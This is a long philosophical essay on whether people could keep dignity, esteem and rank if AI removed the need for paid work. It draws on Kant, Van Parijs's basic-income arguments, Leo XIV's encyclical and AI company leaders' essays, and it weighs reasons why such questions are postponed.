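In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall asked how everyone could have a right to respect when people also have to deserve it. As Lingle explains in *Rethinking Respect*, Darwall answered that the word covers two attitudes. Recognition respect means giving some fact about a person its proper weight when deciding how to act. For example, an official shows recognition respect by listening to a woman because she has a right to appeal, even if the official doesn't think well of her. Appraisal respect means thinking highly of someone, and people earn more or less of it.

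Dignity is the basic standing that gives every person a claim to recognition respect. Esteem is slightly broader than Darwall's appraisal respect, which mainly concerns character, because people also esteem skill, such as a pastry cook's. Rank is a person's place in an order. Everyone in a choir can share the esteem a concert earns, but only one member can hold the rank of best soprano.

Mordacci's *A Short History and Theory of Respect* traces respect back to rank and hierarchy, and credits the Enlightenment, above all Immanuel Kant, with the idea that everyone deserves it equally. The word "dignity" also used to mean the high status of nobles and office-holders, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003).

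Kant was arguing partly against Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that a man's worth is his price, "so much as would be given for the use of his power". By that measure, a translator nobody will hire is worth nothing. Kant granted that people have a price when considered as one kind of animal among others. But he held that they also have a dignity above any price, because they can reason about what they ought to do. An employer who uses a translator's labour must therefore still treat the translator as having value beyond it.

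If Kant is right, people would keep their dignity even if machines drove the price of human work to zero. That is some comfort, but everyone else could still ignore their moral claim to respect.

### What a job adds

Work brings people esteem because it puts them in front of others who can judge what they do. Lingle argues that this kind of respect requires both a favourable judgement and an inclination to see things as the other person does, out of a sense that their view is worth having. Lingle lacks that inclination towards Carolina Herrera, and so can see that she is an excellent fashion designer but cannot sincerely claim to respect her as one.

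A translator gains standing when colleagues ask how to handle an awkward pun. If a machine gave better answers, the colleagues might still admit that the translator was very good, but they would stop asking.

Jobs also give people titles, grades and salaries, which show strangers where they rank. Having a job proves that somebody has value in the labour market, and Dore, in *Dignity and Deprivation*, thinks such proof has become a condition of feeling like a first-class citizen. People tend to treat pay as an objective measure of merit. Dore would like them to attribute high earnings at least as much to luck in genes and upbringing as to merit.

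A secure income does not give people esteem or rank. If everyone gets the same amount whatever they do, receiving it does not show that a person has done anything well. But Dore argues that a basic income would make failing to find work less shameful, because it would blur the line between people who cannot find a job and people who would rather live modestly and write poetry. The long-term unemployed Germans who felt better once they became pensioners may have done so for a similar reason.

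The economist Edmund Phelps defended full-time jobs for poor women partly because a job gives them a sense of contributing to the country's collective project, which he took to be business. The philosopher Van Parijs answered in *Philippe Van Parijs Replies* that it would be terrible if someone convinced these women that their dignity lay in full-time submission to a boss. Van Parijs is right that their dignity does not depend on such work, but Phelps could still be right that a job brings them esteem.

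### The charge of freeloading

People who take without giving also risk losing the esteem they have. The AI Philosopher describes a student fraternity its author joined, where thirty new members cleaned bathrooms every night and cleared tables and washed dishes for about a hundred people. The others mocked, shunned or beat anyone who shirked. If each member's chores took an hour, one member staying in bed would add about two minutes to the work of each of the other 29.

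The complaint against the person in bed rests on reciprocity, the principle that people who accept the benefits of others' work should give something back if they can. Rossiter's *Reciprocity and Basic Income* discusses it as a charge of parasitism. One person is a parasite on another if their economic relationship benefits the parasite and leaves the other worse off. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that people who surf all day off Malibu should support themselves without public money. Elizabeth Anderson and William Galston object to an unconditional income on similar grounds. According to Van Parijs, they hold that able people have an obligation to help the needy, and that a healthy surfer is not needy.

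Whether someone gives something back depends on what counts as a contribution. Rossiter contrasts a narrow view, which counts only what figures like GDP measure, with a broader one that includes goods and services of every kind. On the broader view, a man who looks after his mother contributes a great deal, but the surfer still does not.

### Van Parijs and the surfers

Van Parijs's *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991) made the surfers famous. Its title came from a scare in Hawaii in the early 1970s about hippies arriving to live on welfare. He holds that a just society gives the people with the least freedom as much real freedom as possible. Real freedom requires both the legal right and the means to do whatever one might want to do.

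*Who Exploits Who* (2024) argues that everyone should get an equal share of the value of "external assets", whether or not they work, because nobody alive has a special claim to these assets. External assets are things with a money value that no living person created, such as land, natural resources and what past generations left behind.

Van Parijs illustrates this with two characters called Crazy, who wants to work hard and earn a lot, and Lazy, who doesn't. Suppose they share an island with two equal fields. Crazy farms both, harvests 100 sacks of grain and pays Lazy 20 of them as rent. Lazy does no work but lives on the rent from a field that was as much Lazy's as Crazy's.

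Land and inheritance might fund only a small income, so Van Parijs also treats jobs as assets. If a job pays $60,000 and an equally able applicant would do it for $45,000, the person who holds it gets an extra $15,000 a year because they got the job first. Taxing that $15,000 removes only the part of the salary that comes from luck, so effort is still rewarded. Van Parijs credits Thomas Paine, writing in the 1790s, with the underlying idea that people are owed some payments as members of a community, whatever they contribute or need.

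*Should Surfers Own the Fruits of Paradise?* (Allègre, 2025) objects that an equal share of natural resources gives people a right to use them but not a right to the proceeds. Lazy may then plant a field at any time, but may not collect grain as rent while lying on the beach. The objection has some force because the grain comes from Crazy's work. But Crazy is better off renting the second field than farming only one, and is worse off only compared with an island where Lazy had never lived. Whether the rent is parasitic depends on which comparison is the right one. If both have an equal claim to the island, the comparison with one field each seems fairer.

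Birnbaum (2011) argues in *Should surfers be ostracized?* that two parts of Van Parijs's position conflict. Van Parijs wants a generous basic income, which needs plenty of tax revenue, so he also wants the public to uphold a strong work ethos. Elsewhere he refers to the "moral ugliness of deliberately living at other people's expense". Birnbaum argues that this ethos would largely cancel the freedom the income was meant to bring, because surfers would receive the money but face public disapproval for not working.

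In *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income*, Karl Widerquist answers the reciprocity objection by pointing out that people who own enough assets never have to choose between working and starving. A government that took reciprocity seriously would have to require heirs to work too, or exempt everyone. Stuart White, who had criticised Van Parijs on grounds of reciprocity, now thinks the objection has a powerful answer. In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income*, he combines three replies, one of which appeals to inherited assets, but allows that justice might give other reasons for attaching conditions to a basic income.

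### When nobody's contribution is needed

If the fraternity bought machines that did all the chores, a member who stayed in bed would not leave anyone else with more to do. Likewise, in an economy where nobody works, the surfer doesn't make anyone work longer, so the charge of living off other people's labour fails.

The owners of the machines could still complain, since they would pay the tax, but they would not be working either, so their complaint would be about property. A founder who spent twenty years building an AI company can point to a contribution, but the founder's grandson lives on what others produce, just as the surfer does. Van Parijs's argument would also get stronger as machines built more machines, because living people would have created less of what there was to share. Allègre's distinction would matter less, since using a robot that farms by itself is the same as collecting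 the grain.

A weaker form of the objection might survive. Lister (2020), in *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income*, treats reciprocity as a limit on other duties as well as a duty in its own right. For example, people might owe a fair share only to those who are willing to do their part. A surfer would pass this test only if he were willing to come and help when the power failed, which would be difficult to know before it happened.

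The charge of freeloading is strongest before automation is complete. A nurse who works nights and pays tax may well resent a healthy neighbour who has turned down a job. Nieswandt (2020), in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, describes a possible "class of the superfluous", living on meagre support paid for by their former employers and by those who still work. But *Why We Need a Citizen's Basic Income* reasonably asks how anyone can have a duty to hold a job when there are no jobs.

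Nieswandt doubts that automation will create such a class. In one of her examples, a shoe factory buys robots that halve the labour needed for each pair, and the owner does best by keeping all 100 workers and making 4,000 pairs a day instead of 2,000. The example assumes that enough people want the shoes and that each robot still needs a worker for the finishing touches. An owner whose robots could finish the shoes could expand without hiring anyone.

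While some necessary work remains, people could share it. *Post Work Socialism* (2022) defends this ideal against the view that working should be purely a matter of choice. If the remaining work came to 5 percent of a 40-hour week for every adult, each would owe two hours a week. Anyone who was able to work but refused would be a freeloader in the old sense. But some of the work might be surgery, which takes too much training for people to do it only two hours a week.

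### Marx and the baker

The young Karl Marx was more interested in how work connects people than in fair shares. In his 1844 notes on the economist James Mill, he imagined people producing for one another as human beings and not for sale. A baker, say, puts something of their own character into a loaf, then sees a neighbour eat it and knows that it has met a real need. The neighbour knows who made the loaf and feels that the baker has added something to their life. Marx compared such products to mirrors in which both people could see their own nature.

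This kind of recognition is demanding. As Iser (2026) explains in *Recognition*, recognising someone as a free agent, for instance, means noticing that they are one, valuing them for it, and often taking on obligations to treat them accordingly.

Marx did not think that wage labour provided this kind of recognition. In a market, the neighbour's hunger matters to the baker only as a way of getting paid. On Marx's view, then, the end of paid work would not take this recognition away from most workers, because they never had it. But machines also threaten the ideal, because a neighbour who has a better, machine-made loaf at home doesn't need the baker's.

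Care comes closest to replacing work as a source of standing. A daughter who washes her father's hair meets a need of his, and he knows who is doing it. If a machine could do it more gently, he might still want her to do it, but the need she met would then be for her company. Friends recognise each other without producing anything, but they choose one another, and a shy or difficult person may have none. Neither care nor friendship reaches hundreds of strangers, as a baker's work does.

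Citizenship connects people who don't know each other. Jurors decide a stranger's case, and voters who lose an election accept a government that others chose. Dore would build on this by tying citizenship to community service. People would choose how to serve and file an annual service return with their tax return, with similar checks against cheating.

Whether people won recognition through service would depend on what they did. A volunteer who sweeps a park does little for the neighbours if a machine would have swept it anyway, but a juror may do a great deal for a defendant who wants other citizens to judge the case.

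### Leo XIV on dignity and work

The Catholic Church's main statement on these questions is Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. It is dated 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Pope Leo XIII defended industrial workers.

Leo XIV holds that human dignity is a gift from God, "neither acquired nor earned", and that it does not depend on abilities, wealth, position or even good behaviour. He calls the idea that people must earn or justify their worth "particularly insidious", because it gives more value to those who are more efficient.

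He also values work highly. He writes that it "expresses and enhances the dignity of our lives" and is a normal path to maturity and fulfilment. In his view, people are made in the image of a creator and continue that creator's work when they improve the world, support a family and build things together. Young people form their identity at work, make friends there and learn practical responsibility. Financial help for the poor may be necessary in emergencies, but it cannot be the only response, because the aim is for each person to live with dignity through their own work.

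Leo therefore considers unemployment a grave evil, as John Paul II did. He welcomes machines that take over dangerous or repetitive tasks, but wants protecting jobs to remain the general rule and denies that higher profits can justify systematically sacrificing them. He wants firms that introduce AI to take verifiable measures to protect employment, retrain workers and involve them. He fears that a technically advanced society with jobs for only a few would leave many people idle and without responsibility, combining "material progress and anthropological regression".

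Leo uses "dignity" in four senses, which partly explains how losing a job could threaten dignity even though nobody has to earn it. Ontological dignity belongs to everyone who exists, and nothing can reduce it. Moral dignity depends on how people choose to act, social dignity on their living conditions and the respect they get, and existential dignity on how they see their own worth. An unemployed man keeps his ontological dignity but may lose much of his social and existential dignity.

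Leo can consistently hold that work is part of a full life, just as friendship is, and that people who lack either have no less dignity than anyone else. In practice, though, officials who believe that work is the normal path to maturity may treat adults without it as immature. If a government also gave cash only in emergencies, claimants would have to show that they deserved help, which could bring back the test of worth that Leo rejects.

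Leo's encyclical offers less guidance to a society that has no jobs to protect. Catholic Stand's *Magnifica Humanitas*, an essay on the encyclical, criticizes it for using categories from 1891 and 1981 that assume work normally means paid employment. The essay would start instead from Genesis, where God puts man in a garden "to till it and keep it", and count care, stewardship and worship as work.

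The criticism is mostly fair, though Leo writes that where work is shrinking, people must rethink its nature and its connection to citizenship. The essay's own proposal would still work well if paid jobs ended. It would be harder to sustain if machines tilled the garden better than people do, though worship, like the rituals Bostrom mentions, would still need people.

### Ten lake houses

Even a society that gave everyone dignity and plenty of money would have trouble with rank, because some goods, such as the longest yacht, are positional and cannot go to everyone. Suppose a lake has room for ten houses and a hundred households want one, each willing to spend up to a quarter of its income on rent. The eleventh-richest household earns $200,000 a year, so it offers up to $50,000. The ten richest households each pay slightly more than that and get the houses.

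Now suppose machines make everybody ten times richer. The eleventh household offers $500,000, the top ten pay slightly more, and the same ten households live by the lake. The other ninety can buy ten times as much of most things but still can't live there. Most of the gain from this bidding goes to whoever owns the houses.

A basic income that added the same sum to every income would not change who gets the houses, because the order of the bidders would stay the same. Narrowing the gaps between incomes would help more. If all incomes were equal, the houses would go to the households that would give up the most to live there.

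The end of paid work could make it harder for people to change their economic rank. Someone with a low rank today can train as a surgeon, or see a daughter become one. If nobody could earn more by working, the ranking when jobs ran out might last for generations, with inheritance and lucky investments as the main ways to move up.

Some of this harm is avoidable, because many people just like lakes. Machines could dig another one, or the hundred households could take turns in the ten houses, for about five weeks a year each. Neither solution would please a man who wanted a lake house because his neighbours had none, and a second lake would make his house worth less to him.

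### Many small contests

Esteem should be easier to spread than scarce goods such as lake houses because people can be good at different things. Suppose a hundred adults in a village hold one contest and admire only the top ten. Ninety would then go without esteem. If they held ten contests in unrelated skills, each person would have about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of missing the top ten every time, so about 65 people would reach it at least once. Fewer would if the skills overlapped, since good runners are often good at football too.

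Contests also differ in prestige, so a world chess champion outranks the winner of a village quiz. If Lingle is right, outsiders may also acknowledge a skill without really respecting the person who has it, as with Herrera's dresses. Most esteem would therefore have to come from fellow club members. That may be enough, since few people now expect admiration from anyone but their friends and colleagues.

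*Three kinds of self-respect in Rawls* draws a related distinction between respecting oneself as a person and being confident that one's pursuits have value, and compares it to the different roles of basic institutions and communities of interest. Courts and constitutions can support people's respect for themselves as persons, while a choir or an allotment society may do more for their confidence in their pursuits.

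Small contests help only if they stay small. A single online league table for singers would rank the village's best soprano against millions of others. Contests also do nothing for people who are not especially good at anything. Esteem for character is more promising for them, because neighbours can think highly of everyone who is honest and keeps promises, and one person's honesty does not lower the esteem others receive.

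### Parents, pets and machines

People would also need some standing in relation to the machines. At a workshop on what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that future beings will differ greatly in power and intelligence. He advised aiming for "healthy asymmetric" relations, like those between parent and child, according to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*.

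The comparison is encouraging in one way, since a person can evidently have secure standing in a very unequal relationship. A toddler contributes nothing and has no bargaining power, yet good parents arrange their lives around the child.

One objection to the comparison with children is that most of the people concerned would be adults. Parents decide when a child goes to bed and where it goes to school, and they do this well if the child eventually stops needing them. People living alongside machines that kept improving might never stop needing the machines, and a dependence that is healthy in childhood could be humiliating if it lasted a lifetime.

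Without the prospect of growing up, people would be more like pets than children. A dog can be happy, well fed and loved, but its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when it dies. Children also have relatives, teachers and courts that can step in against a cruel parent, whereas there might be nobody strong enough to step in against the most capable machines.

Humphries (2021) argues in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect* that respect for people as agents supports the republican ideal of not being vulnerable to others. By this standard, even a dog with a kind owner lacks something important, because its good life depends entirely on the owner staying kind.

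An elderly mother with capable grown-up children may be a better model of people's standing among machines. Her children are stronger than she is and better with money, and she will never catch up. But as long as her mind is sound, she decides whether to sell her house, and they can only advise her. Their affection protects her, and so do laws that other people enforce. People living among machines would need both kinds of protection.

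If people have dignity because they can reason, as Kant held, then much better reasoners might seem to have more of it. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to treat the capacity to reason as a threshold and ignore differences above it, much as courts give a professor and a slow reader the same rights. This would protect people from being ranked below machines, though it might also oblige them to accept some machines as equals. Young children and people with severe dementia might also fall below the threshold. Leo's view avoids that last problem, but only for people who share his faith.

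### Citizens nobody needs

Equal citizenship without contribution has some precedent. Adults with severe disabilities who have never had a job can own property and go to court, and in many countries they can vote. The precedent is limited, because a working majority extended those rights to a minority. If nobody worked, there would be no working majority to grant such rights, though there would also be none to look down on people without jobs.

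Rights that now depend on a work record, such as many pensions, would have to depend on membership instead, as Van Parijs's basic income does. Who counts as a member would then matter a great deal. A foreign nurse can win entry to a rich country today because its hospitals need her. If machines did the nursing, she would have nothing to offer in exchange, and a country that treated its citizens generously might have even more reason to keep her out.

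Competition between countries could also strain equal citizenship. At the same workshop, Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that competitive pressure sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied that with only two states, there is an equilibrium in which welfare survives. This is only partly reassuring, because the world has nearly two hundred states, even if only a few lead in AI.

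Citizens would also need to keep the right to be consulted. If a machine could predict how everyone would vote after careful thought, ministers could follow its predictions instead of holding an election. The policies might be just what people wanted, but nobody would have to listen to anyone, persuade a neighbour or accept defeat by people they disagreed with. The same machine might foresee the disabled woman's appeal and restore her allowance before she complained. She would probably be glad of the money, but she would still need the right to a hearing in case the machine later made a mistake about her.

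## Why these questions are often set aside

A minister who has to keep hospitals open this winter may see no need to decide now who should hear appeals against machines' decisions in thirty years. People give at least seven reasons for postponing such questions or refusing to ask them. Each reason is sensible in some cases, but becomes an evasion when people use it to dismiss a question it leaves unanswered.

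### New jobs have always appeared

Past fears about automation have mostly proved wrong. The New York Review of Books recounts that President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission to study automation, but by the time it reported in 1966, the American economy was close to full employment and the worry faded. Susskind agrees that there has nearly always been enough work since modern growth began three centuries ago.

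Several company leaders expect this to continue. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's founder Mark Zuckerberg predicts more employment over time. According to Richard Hanania's *Stop Talking about AI Job Loss and Take Productivity Seriously*, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also appeals to history. Hanania thinks Huang is too cautious, and that there will always be work even if machines do everything better and more cheaply.

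In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei explains why the optimists have been right so far. If machines take over 90 percent of the work of a harvest, a farm worker who does the other 10 percent can handle ten times the crop, and so becomes more valuable. When machines take over that 10 percent too, the worker moves to a factory, where the work is fairly similar.

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, would still bet "pretty strongly" against a repeat of the move to factory work. That move worked because people could do jobs in factories that machines could not, but AI is acquiring the general abilities that any new office job would require. A graduate who could not find work in finance used to be able to try consulting or law, but AI may affect all three fields at about the same time. AI companies also look for tasks their models fail at and train the next model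 on them, so the gaps that keep people employed may close quickly.

The evidence so far doesn't fully support either side. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to affect entry-level office jobs more and was "delighted to be wrong", according to The Post Millennial's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that useless people could be pacified*. But Elon Musk expects machines to do every job much better than any human within ten years, according to Robertson's *If Elon Musk is right and AI makes jobs extinct* (2026).

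The historical record is a good reason to think mass unemployment less likely, but unlikely disasters can still be worth preparing for, which is why people insure their houses against fire. The record is also much weaker evidence about machines that would outdo everyone at everything, because no past technology did that. Even if Hanania is right that there will always be work, a translator might earn two dollars an hour and have no say in how machines run the country.

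### Hunter-gatherers and the subsistence farmer

Amodei's earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) contains the best-known appeal to the limits of imagination. Amodei suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting and its rituals, and would have seen no purpose in a well-fed technological society. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have "fake jobs" and are playing games to entertain themselves. Altman hopes that the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to people now and feel very important to those who do them.

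The two men say rather little about what people would live for, who would answer for decisions, or how people would stand among one another:

| Essay | Purpose | Responsibility | Status | Left for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024, on work and meaning | It comes mostly from relationships, and people can enjoy hard projects that AI could do better | Nothing on who answers for machines' decisions | People want some competition, but few mind not being the best | How the economy should work, and a fuller discussion |
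| Altman, 2025 | People will find new things to do and to want | Society should set broad limits on how people use AI | People care what other people think and do, and care little about machines | A new social contract, which would develop gradually |
| Amodei, 2026 | It is "a matter of attitude" | Governments and AI companies need oversight, and AI could end up directing a person's every move | People must stop tying self-worth to economic value, and some could form an "underclass" | Reorganising markets and protecting human purpose, with AI's help |

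About one in eight paragraphs in Amodei's 2024 section on work and meaning dealt with meaning. He said the section was short because he lacked clear answers, and that he hoped to write more later. Fifteen months later, he wrote at length about jobs, taxes and concentrated wealth, but covered human purpose in a single item in a list of possible indirect effects. In 2024 he had also raised the possibility of AI systems distributing resources to people based on what the systems judged worth rewarding in them. This would give machines a lot of influence over both income and status, but he did not pursue the idea.

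Altman has since repeated his prediction with more confidence. In October 2025 he brought up the farmer again and said he was willing to bet on "human drives being what they are", according to Futurism's *Altman Reality*. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that after superintelligence people would be much busier than they expected, and would complain about it but "secretly" be happy, according to IBTimes UK's *'Secretly We're Going to Be Happy'*.

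As both analogies show, people are bad at guessing what their descendants will care about. But the hunter-gatherers' descendants had to grow food, and the farmer's descendants had to drive lorries and nurse the sick. The examples show people finding new purposes when one kind of necessary work replaces another, not when no work is necessary. If the jobs of the future really are games, they are artificial purposes, and people disagree about whether a life of those would be enough.

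The analogies also leave out the people who lived through the change. Scripter's truck driver, who built a life around driving, would find little comfort in hearing that people a thousand years from now will be busy and content.

Amodei has a better argument, which doesn't rely on hunter-gatherers. He says he can spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster, and it doesn't matter to him that someone else is much better at it. This is a good answer to people who fear that machines will outdo them, but a weaker one to people who fear that nobody will need them, since most people who aren't the best at their jobs today are still useful to someone. Amodei acknowledges this difference but doesn't think it matters very much.

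### Survival first

Altman proposes that people first solve the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. The next step would be to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The case for this order is that the question of human purpose would no longer arise if badly aligned machines killed everyone.

But putting alignment first does not oblige everyone to work on it. Other people can study these questions at the same time, just as a hospital trains physiotherapists while its surgeons operate. Most people who understand pensions, courts or schools could contribute little to alignment research anyway. The two tasks also overlap, because building machines that act on what people want over the long term requires finding out whether people want to be needed, and for what.

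Emergencies can also follow one another indefinitely. *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI lecture given in a personal capacity, says AI systems had just found so many serious flaws in the internet's basic software that some people were calling the month "Black October". The author expects another emergency the next month and fears that governments will make most of their AI policy in this rush.

The lecture's main example is a company that can do almost everything without human labour. If its managers only slow it down, they have a strong reason to give up control, and so do their competitors. Each decision may be sensible, but together they could end human control of the economy. People who put safety first are therefore evading the later questions if they leave them to others who are making such decisions in the meantime.

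### Leaving it to wiser successors

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a more careful kind of delay, which he calls "viatopia". In this condition, humanity would not yet have chosen a particular future but could still go on to reach a nearly ideal one. Viatopia resembles the "long reflection", a period in which people would first make themselves safe from extinction and then take their time deciding what to value.

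There is a good case for setting these questions aside for now. Many moral views that people held confidently a century ago now seem monstrous, and today's may look no better to future generations. People who disagree about almost everything else could still agree not to make a permanent choice too early.

Whether to wait depends partly on who might act first. Suppose people choosing now would have a 60 percent chance of getting some large question right, and their better-informed grandchildren would have an 80 percent chance. If there is a 30 percent risk that a dictator or a company will settle the matter badly in the meantime, waiting gives only a 56 percent chance of a good result (0.7 × 0.8). Waiting is better only if that risk is below 25 percent.

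Somebody therefore has to make decisions now to keep the choice open. These may include some of the permanent decisions that the reflection was supposed to be about. Making extinction very unlikely, for example, could require some form of world government. Nobody knows who would have the authority to declare the reflection over. Deferring to wiser successors is reasonable for people who protect their successors' power to choose, and is otherwise an evasion.

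Amodei hopes to leave part of the problem to wiser AI. His 2026 essay presents taxes and other economic measures as ways to gain time until AI can help people restructure markets and protect human purpose. Trustworthy AI might be a very good adviser, but if people had lost the judgment that Yao wants schools and offices to preserve, they might not be able to tell good advice from bad.

### Letting people decide for themselves

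Liberal neutrality is the principle that a state should not favour one view of the good life over another. Zuckerberg applies a similar idea to AI, holding that there is no single objective answer to what makes the best life, so companies should give everyone superintelligence and let them decide what matters. There are good reasons for this view. A nun, a surfer and a mathematician want different lives, and a government that promoted particular purposes would probably choose the ones its officials preferred.

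Susskind doubts that a state could stay neutral if work ran out. Liberal philosophers have mostly assumed that the market would offer enough jobs for people to choose how much meaning they wanted from work. John Rawls, for instance, left meaningful work off his list of basic goods that a just society distributes. If there were too few jobs, a government that created some would favour people who find meaning in work, while one that did nothing would favour those who find it in family, community or politics.

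Susskind distinguishes two versions of the principle. Strong neutrality requires a government to help every way of life equally, and no government manages that. Weak neutrality requires only that a government not adopt a policy because it thinks one way of life is better. A state pension, for example, encourages leisure in old age, but it is probably neutral in the weak sense because its designers wanted to give retired people an income. Susskind argues that AI will make even weak neutrality impractical, because nobody can make a full case for a basic income over guaranteed jobs, or the reverse, without a view of what makes life good.

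That may go too far, since a government could pick the scheme that cost less or won a referendum. But voters in the referendum would still need to think about what kind of life each scheme made possible. Neutrality restricts what states may do, so it gives citizens no reason to avoid the subject.

It also does not remove the need for companies to make such choices. Zuckerberg describes a personal AI agent that works around the clock to improve its owner's relationships, health and hobbies. His own agent plans recipes for him and his daughter, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions while they bake. Somebody decided that it should help with the baking rather than have a cake delivered. That seems a good decision, but it depends on a view about which things are worth leaving to people.

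### Distrust of utopias

Planners who felt sure they knew the ideal society have often been willing to force it on other people. Amodei warns against treating AI's benefits as a prophecy of salvation, and Zuckerberg observes that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not gone well. This caution matters even more if AI could make a plan permanent.

It is a good reason to reject any scheme that would tell everyone how to live. But the people who designed state pensions did not need a theory of the perfect old age, and people can likewise discuss who should own the machines, or hear appeals against their decisions, without first agreeing on how to live.

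People evade these questions when they distrust only proposals for change. *The Silent Consensus* argues that many people in AI already picture a future in which humans lose their leading place in the world, though they rarely say so aloud. Refusing on principle to describe an alternative makes that future a little more likely. Some alternatives do not require a blueprint. One proposal would let communities live by very different values and mainly guarantee that anyone could leave.

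### Cures and cheques

People who ask about purpose sometimes get an answer about medicine. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) thinks technology leaders who otherwise disagree have settled on curing cancer as their main argument for AI. Teslo cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64 percent said they worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. Teslo believes they fear for their place in the world as well as their pay.

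Teslo attributes the mismatch to people having lost much of the shared language for dignity and purpose that religion and civic life used to provide, while they still know how to talk about health and comfort. This seems plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

The poll evidence for Teslo's view is less clear. Americans strongly prefer that the response to AI create well-paid jobs rather than provide income support. They may want the purpose that a job brings, or they may just doubt that a government would keep paying them. Teslo also holds that curing disease would not be worth it if most people's existence permanently lost its point. The parents of a child with leukaemia could reasonably disagree, but they too would need to know what their child could look forward to after being cured.

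People can also answer a different question with a proposal about money. IBTimes UK reports that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and trials of a 32-hour week without a pay cut. These are serious answers to questions about income and free time. They would be evasions only if someone gave them in reply to the question of who would make the decisions.

Years earlier, while working at OpenAI, Amodei reportedly suggested to colleagues that a cruder substitute, immersive video games, might ease the political strife that joblessness could cause. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Reportedly Floated Immersive Video Games* stresses that this was an idea in an internal chat and never a policy. Games can give people something to strive for, as Suits argued, but a better game would not address the complaint of people who are angry about losing their income and influence.

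### What company leaders stand to gain

Leaders of AI companies have a financial interest in reassuring the public, because frightened people might demand laws that would make the companies less valuable. Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Altman's 2025 essay as an attempt to convince people that everything will be fine when, in his view, by default it will not be.

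That interest is a reason to check Altman's claims, but he could profit from saying that people will always find something to do and still be right. Self-interest could also explain alarming predictions as easily as reassuring ones. Amodei has warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and a cynic could call that advertising, since he is also telling employers how capable the product is.

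The old messages about video games suggest that Amodei was worrying about joblessness long before most people, and he has since voiced that worry in public. They don't show him telling investors one thing and the public another, or burying the company's research, which would be better evidence of bad faith.

These questions may also be neglected simply because it is nobody's job to think about them. One attendee of a December 2025 workshop on the subject thought this was the main reason there had been little technical discussion of economics and politics.

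### Workshops, and visions without a route

The charge of neglect is only partly true. Bostrom has written a book on these questions, Lederman a long essay, and Leo XIV an encyclical. Jack Clark published an Oxford lecture on how to deal with AI's success in *Import AI 458* (2026), along with a short story about a good outcome. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier sees a consensus emerging that human relationships will be what is left when machines do everything else.

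Researchers have also met regularly to discuss civilisation after human-level AI. At the first workshop, in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative societies could survive against rivals that cared only about growth. Anna Yelizarova examined where wealth might concentrate, and Tianyi Alex Qiu presented evidence that AI output shapes what people write, which could entrench particular values. A second workshop followed in San Diego that December. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced a third for May 2026 in Berkeley, covering political systems in a world that no longer needs people, the roles AI systems might take on, and cultural and moral change.

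The attention these questions have received has not yet produced a plan. David Duvenaud, who helped organise the post-AGI workshops, hoped the first one would show people that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there". He feared it would instead give the impression that experts were calmly handling the situation (Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*).

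A 2026 survey found many positive visions, which is slightly more encouraging. One group relies on abundance to make cooperation more attractive than conflict, a second relies on communities that people are free to leave, and a third includes Viatopia. In a fourth, humanity bargains with its AI successors for a limited share of the universe. In a fifth, AI works out what people would want if they had thought about it properly.

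Most of these visions describe a stable world, with little about how to get there from this one or what somebody should do first. They leave out the years when AI is already powerful, the new institutions don't exist yet, and several groups are competing for control. Many also leave unclear whether people would still make the important decisions or only benefit from decisions that machines made.

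### Decisions that are hard to reverse

One way to choose is to ask whether people who came to regret a decision would still have the power to change it. At least four decisions seem to fail this test:

- **Who commands automated forces.** If a handful of people could run a drone army alone, as Amodei fears, voters could not easily take it back from them.
- **Who owns the machines.** Amodei shares the fear that people will lose political influence once the economy no longer needs them. If they wait until then, they may have to rely on the owners' goodwill.
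- **Whether AI systems can own property or hold office.** A parliament could grant such rights in an afternoon. It might find them very hard to withdraw once the machines, or the people behind them, controlled much of the economy.
- **Which skills people stop passing on.** If a profession trained no beginners for thirty years, few people would be left who could teach it.

An early decision on these matters need not be permanent. Constitutions can be amended, though with difficulty, and a parliament could require its successors to renew a rule every ten years. The level of a basic income and the length of the working week also matter a great deal, but a government that got either wrong could correct it in the next budget, as long as voters could still force it to.
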